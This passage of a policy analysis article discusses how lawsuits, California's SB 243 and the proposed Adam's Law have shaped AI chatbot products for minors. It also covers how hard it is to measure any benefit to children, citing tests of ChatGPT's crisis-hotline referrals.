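| OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, August 2026 | Families were suing, and 42 attorneys general were investigating | SB 243 in force, Adam's Law 13 days from passage |

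SB 243 required none of these four changes. Lawsuits came before all of them and probably explain them better, although proposed laws may have added pressure. For example, Character.AI announced its ban the day after Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, but by then it had been facing lawsuits over children's deaths for a year.

Lawsuits can also change products. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion to settle the states' case over social media and teenagers' mental health, according to CalMatters. It also agreed to limit "likes" on minors' accounts and stop notifications during school hours. These changes concern Facebook and Instagram, but they show that a settlement can impose design requirements without a new law. A settlement binds only the companies that sign it, so their rivals can keep features that the settlement restricts.

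There is little evidence so far for the prediction that protecting children would stop companies from making products for them. OpenAI created a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, with quizzes and a tutoring mode, while it faced lawsuits and the prospect of a stricter law. No major developer announced that it was leaving California because of SB 243. But SB 243 was a mild law, so the response to it is weak evidence of how companies will respond to time limits, age checks and audits.

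Adam's Law makes it much easier to exclude children than to serve them. An operator that keeps minors out has to check ages and publish its method, but it avoids the risk assessments, audits and design duties. A small tutoring company might decide that serving teenagers isn't worth the expense. If the maker of a sexual companion chatbot excluded minors, that would be a success for the law, provided the age checks work.

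### Looking for a benefit to children

No published study has measured whether a chatbot law reduced self-harm, dependence or any other harm among children. SB 243 requires operators to report annually to California's Office of Suicide Prevention from July 2027. These reports should show more about what operators do, but a count of crisis referrals can't show how many children got help.

The Youth AI Safety Institute's tests give a rough idea of what has happened under the first law, SB 243, which was in force throughout them. ChatGPT named a hotline less often in reply to prompts about suicide and self-harm after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens than before it. This doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the law, because the law requires a referral when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and some of the prompts may not have done so. But it shows that the help a teenager receives can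 decline while a required procedure is in place.

Once the main duties of Adam's Law begin in July 2027, researchers could learn more by comparing teenagers in California with those in states without similar rules. They would need to collect data before then, and the comparison would work only if companies limited the changes to California. If OpenAI applies the same defaults across the country, the law could protect more children, but its effect would be harder to measure.
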